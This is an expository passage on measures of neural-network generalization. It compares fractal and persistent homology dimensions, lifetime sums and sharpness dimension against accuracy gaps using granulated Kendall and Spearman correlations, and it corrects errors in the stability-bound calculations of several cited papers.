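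Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two quantities put the runs in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the cross-entropy dimension and the accuracy gap was 0.93, compared with 0.86 for a dimension based on the ordinary distance between parameters. On MNIST, the corresponding correlations were 0.73 and 0.62 for a five-layer network, and 0.89 and 0.80 for a seven-layer one.

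The theorem requires a loss that is both continuous and bounded, and neither loss in this comparison meets both conditions. The paper also includes a regression task, predicting California house prices, in which the dimension and the gap are computed from the same loss. On this task, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.77 for the five-layer network, and 0.77 and 0.40 for the seven-layer network.

### The granulated Kendall coefficient

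A measure can correlate with the gap over the whole grid simply because both respond to the learning rate. Researchers try to detect this with a variant of Kendall's coefficient τ. The ordinary coefficient is the share of pairs of runs that the measure and the gap order the same way, minus the share that they order differently. A grid of 36 runs has 630 pairs, and if there are no ties, τ = 0.6 means that the measure and the gap order 80% of them the same way.

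The granulated coefficient, which Dupuis and colleagues credit to Jiang and colleagues, compares only runs that differ in one setting. For the learning rate, we fix the batch size, compute τ over the six runs with different learning rates, and average the result over the six batch sizes. We compute the coefficient for the batch size the same way, with the two settings swapped. The average granulated coefficient is the mean of these two coefficients.

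In 2024, Andreeva and colleagues found a case where this makes a large difference. For a vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, the cross-entropy dimension had an ordinary τ of 0.61. Its granulated coefficient was 0.93 for the learning rate but −0.67 for the batch size, averaging 0.13. Among runs that differed only in batch size, the dimension put about five in six pairs in the wrong order.

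### The zero-one loss throughout

Andreeva and colleagues mainly aimed to test lifetime sums and positive magnitude. They started from trained networks with high training accuracy and ran 5,000 more steps with Adam, a common variant of SGD, on a six-by-six grid of learning rates and batch sizes. They measured distances between models using the Euclidean distance between parameters, cross-entropy and the zero-one loss. In every case the outcome was the accuracy gap, which was the worst test error along the path minus the final training error.

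The table shows results for the lifetime sum E₁ on two transformers and two graph networks, which process images converted into graphs. Each cell lists the average granulated coefficient first, then the ordinary τ.

| Network and data | Euclidean | Cross-entropy | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 0.32 / 0.76 | 0.81 / 0.86 | 0.81 / 0.87 |
| Swin, CIFAR-100 | 0.69 / 0.74 | 0.58 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.61 |
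| GraphSAGE, MNIST | 0.74 / 0.60 | 0.70 / 0.77 | 0.66 / 0.74 |
| GatedGCN, MNIST | 0.84 / 0.54 | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.82 / 0.82 |

(The paper prints 0.74 as the Euclidean average for Swin, but the two coefficients behind it, 0.63 and 0.75, average 0.69.)

The improvement from 0.32 to 0.81 on the ViT is not typical. On the other three networks, the Euclidean distance has the highest granulated coefficient, although the ordinary τ is higher for the other two distances on the graph networks. The Euclidean results for the transformers may also be worse because the researchers projected the parameters onto fewer dimensions to save memory. Cross-entropy and the zero-one loss give similar results throughout.

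The loss meets the theorem's conditions under the zero-one distance, but the experiment tests only the complexity term of the bound, not the information term.

The zero-one distance also depends only on which training examples each model gets right. If every model on a path classifies the whole training set correctly, all distances and the lifetime sum are 0, whatever the test accuracy is. The information term then has to account for almost the entire gap. The lifetime sum can distinguish between runs only if some training examples still switch between right and wrong.

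Andreeva and colleagues also fitted a persistent homology dimension with the zero-one distance, even though its true value is always 0. The fit still returns a number because it uses a limited range of sample sizes. The average granulated coefficient of this number was 0.37 on the ViT and close to zero on the two graph networks.

### A computed bound and its stability estimate

The 2025 paper by Tuci and colleagues also uses the zero-one loss for its table of gaps and bounds, in which the bounds run from about 48% to 105%. For a path of T = 500 models, the bound is

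2 · √(2 ln T / J) + 2Jβ

where β is the random set stability and J is a free parameter that must divide n. The first term comes from Massart's lemma, so the formula contains no Lipschitz constant. But β has to come from an experiment. The researchers trained each network for 500 further steps, replaced 50 of the training examples and trained again with the same random seed. They did this for five seeds.

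According to the main text, the researchers then matched each model on the first path with the closest model on the second, and took the largest difference among these pairs. It defines the difference between two models as the largest difference in their loss on any of 500 held-out examples. With the zero-one loss, that difference is 0 or 1 for any pair of models, as in the all-or-nothing argument. After averaging over five seeds and dividing by the 50 replaced examples, β would have to be a multiple of 0.004, but the reported values lie between 0.000064 and 0.00055.

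Algorithm 1 in the appendix explains the discrepancy. It averages the differences over the evaluation examples before it finds the closest model, so it computes the share of examples that exactly one of the two models gets right. The reported numbers fit this reading, since multiplying each β by 50 and then by 500 gives the counts in the third column of the next table, which are all multiples of 0.2, as averages of five whole numbers must be. In the last row the reported standard deviation is 0, so exactly two examples differed in each of the five runs.

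| Network and learning rate | Batch size | Examples that differ, out of 500 | Largest accuracy gap | Reported bound | Bound with a better J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, 0.0001 | 64 | 11.8 | 10.2% | 104% | 68% |
| ViT, 0.0001 | 128 | 13.8 | 12.8% | 105% | 72% |
| ViT, 0.00001 | 64 | 5.4 | 7.2% | 68% | 55% |
| ViT, 0.00001 | 128 | 5.6 | 6.4% | 69% | 56% |
| GraphSAGE, 0.0001 | 64 | 6.4 | 5.5% | 76% | 57% |
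| GraphSAGE, 0.0001 | 128 | 6.6 | 5.2% | 76% | 58% |
| GraphSAGE, 0.00001 | 64 | 1.6 | 4.6% | 48% | 38% |
| GraphSAGE, 0.00001 | 128 | 2.0 | 4.8% | 49% | 40% |

Every run would have given a difference of 1 under the definition in the main text, because the counts and their standard deviations imply that at least one example differed each time. Then β would be 0.02, and the bound would be about 240% even with the best J.

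An average over examples could be enough for a valid bound, but it would have to include the examples used in the proof of the main lemma. That proof compares the two models on fresh examples and on the replaced examples. Algorithm 1 removes the replacement examples from its evaluation set, and the appendix describes evaluating on both examples the networks saw in training and unseen ones.

For the memorising classifier in the earlier coin-flip example, the estimate of β is 0 even though the accuracy gap is 50 points, because replacing 50 training examples changes none of its predictions on the remaining training examples or on new inputs. Tuci and colleagues call their estimate optimistic for a different reason, which is that nobody can check every possible example. The percentages in the table are therefore estimates rather than guarantees.

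The last column corrects an error that makes the reported bounds too large. Setting the derivative of the formula to zero gives the best J as

J = (ln T)^(1/3) / (2^(1/3) · β^(2/3))

The appendix has (ln T)^(−1/3) where it should have (ln T)^(1/3), which makes J too small by a factor of about 3.4. The reported bounds match the values of J from the appendix's formula, which are 50 and 125 for the ViT and 100 and 250 for GraphSAGE. If 50 and 125 both divide n, so does 250, and by the same reasoning 500 is allowed for GraphSAGE. With J = 250 for the ViT and J = 500 for GraphSAGE, all eight bounds fall below 100%.

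The paper also reports that smaller gaps go with smaller values of β. This is true when the learning rate changes. When only the batch size changes, the order is right in two of the four cases. In the other two it is wrong, but the values of β differ by less than their standard deviation across seeds.

### Reporting both gaps

The 2016 paper that gave the original stability proof for SGD already plotted both the accuracy gap and the cross-entropy gap for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Halving the step size roughly halved both. In the proof for convex losses, the bound on the loss gap is proportional to the step size, but that proof covers neither neural networks nor the zero-one loss.

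The same experiments trained pairs of networks on data sets that differed in one example and tracked the distance between their parameters. This distance grew sublinearly with the number of training steps, even where the theory allowed exponential growth, and it often rose together with the generalization gap. It directly measures argument stability, which depends on the training loss, not the evaluation loss. Concluding that networks with similar parameters have similar error rates still requires assuming that few examples have scores near zero.

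*Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (April 2026) reports both gaps for a language model. Tuci and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They used 25 combinations of learning rate and batch size for SGD with and without momentum, and 36 combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay for AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay.

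Estimates of the sharpness dimension, especially smoothed ones, had the most consistent positive correlations with the two gaps across the three optimizers. The classical measure of sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, correlated strongly and negatively with both gaps under AdamW. Lifetime sums and persistent homology dimensions were useful in some settings but less consistent.

The sharpness dimension is computed from the second derivatives of the training loss, so its value is the same whichever gap we compare it with. The theorem behind it does not cover the zero-one gap. The loss and the errors can move in opposite directions during training, so reporting both gaps lets readers check whether a pattern in the loss also appears in the errors.

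### What a correlation can show

A high rank correlation with the accuracy gap does not show that a theorem's bound holds for the zero-one loss. The bound limits the size of the gap, but the correlation depends only on the order of the runs and would be the same if every accuracy gap were five times as large.

The theorems do not predict a correlation, even for a loss that satisfies their conditions. They give only an upper limit on the gap, so a run with a complex path can have a small gap, and a run with a simple path can have a large one if its information term is large. The strength of a correlation therefore neither confirms nor refutes a theorem. A correlation can show that a measure may be useful for predicting which runs generalize better, provided the measure adds information beyond the training settings.

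Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* by repeating the experiments of Dupuis and colleagues. The table gives Spearman correlations with the accuracy gap for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and with the loss gap for house prices.

| Network and data | Cross-entropy or regression dimension, 2023 | Same dimension, repeated | Norm of final parameters | Learning rate divided by batch size |
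|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, MNIST | 0.73 | 0.77 | −0.93 | −0.95 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.89 | 0.88 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | −0.31 | −0.98 | −0.98 |
| 5 layers, house prices | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| 7 layers, house prices | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.15 |

Most of the results held up, but the AlexNet correlation changed sign. Several runs with high learning rates had very large dimensions and small generalization gaps, and Tan and colleagues could not find out why the earlier study had no such runs. The AlexNet correlation for the Euclidean dimension held up, at 0.85.

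On the classification tasks, the ratio of learning rate to batch size predicted the order of the accuracy gaps better than either dimension did. This ratio is known before training starts. The norm of the final parameters did about as well, and it takes much less computation than a dimension.

To see what the dimensions add, Tan and colleagues fixed the batch size, fitted the dimension and the gap separately to the learning rate, and correlated the residuals. For the seven-layer network on MNIST, the cross-entropy dimension correlated positively with the gap at all six batch sizes, from 0.82 at the smallest to 0.30 at the largest. For the five-layer network, the correlation was statistically significant at only three batch sizes. On house prices, seven of the twelve correlations were significantly negative, so in those seven cases a larger dimension went with a smaller gap after accounting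 for the learning rate.

A second test checked whether the dimension and the gap are independent given the learning rate and batch size. On MNIST, 20 of the 24 tests found no significant dependence, but with only ten random seeds per setting, they could easily miss a weak relationship. On house prices, most of the tests found a significant dependence.

Tan and colleagues also started training from networks that had already been fitted to random labels. Training these networks on the true labels produces models that generalize badly. For AlexNet, both dimensions were higher for these models, as the theory suggests. For a five-layer network on MNIST and another convolutional network on CIFAR-10, both dimensions were lower, the opposite of what the theory suggests.

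Another experiment varied the width of a network on CIFAR-100. As the width grew, test accuracy rose, fell and rose again, a pattern known as double descent. The Euclidean dimension showed a similar pattern, but the accuracy gap changed steadily in one direction, and neither dimension tracked it.

They suggest that practical training may violate the theorems' assumptions, or that the information term may dominate the bounds. Their own study is also limited to plain SGD with constant learning rates and no batch normalisation, to match the theory, and they find no pattern that explains when the dimensions fail. For classification, they measure the accuracy gap, as in the original experiments, so these failures do not test the theorems on the losses the theorems cover.

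The April 2026 paper comes closest to a reply. Two of its authors, Tolga Birdal and Umut Şimşekli, had helped develop the earlier measures. On a three-layer network with 12,960 parameters, trained on MNIST, the paper reports that both kinds of persistent homology dimension failed to capture generalization and that lifetime sums had only a weak positive correlation with the gap. It suggests that such measures may fail when training uses large step sizes, and it reports higher correlations for the sharpness dimension. On a five-layer network with 278,800 parameters, however, one version of the persistent homology dimension had the highest average granulated coefficient, slightly ahead of the sharpness dimension, which had the highest ordinary τ.

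The objection about training settings also applies to the sharpness dimension, because its formula includes the learning rate α. Each curvature h enters as |1 − αh|, so changing α changes the dimension even if the curvatures stay the same. A granulated coefficient for the learning rate can't separate this direct effect from information about the model. The coefficient for the batch size is more informative, because it compares runs with the same α.
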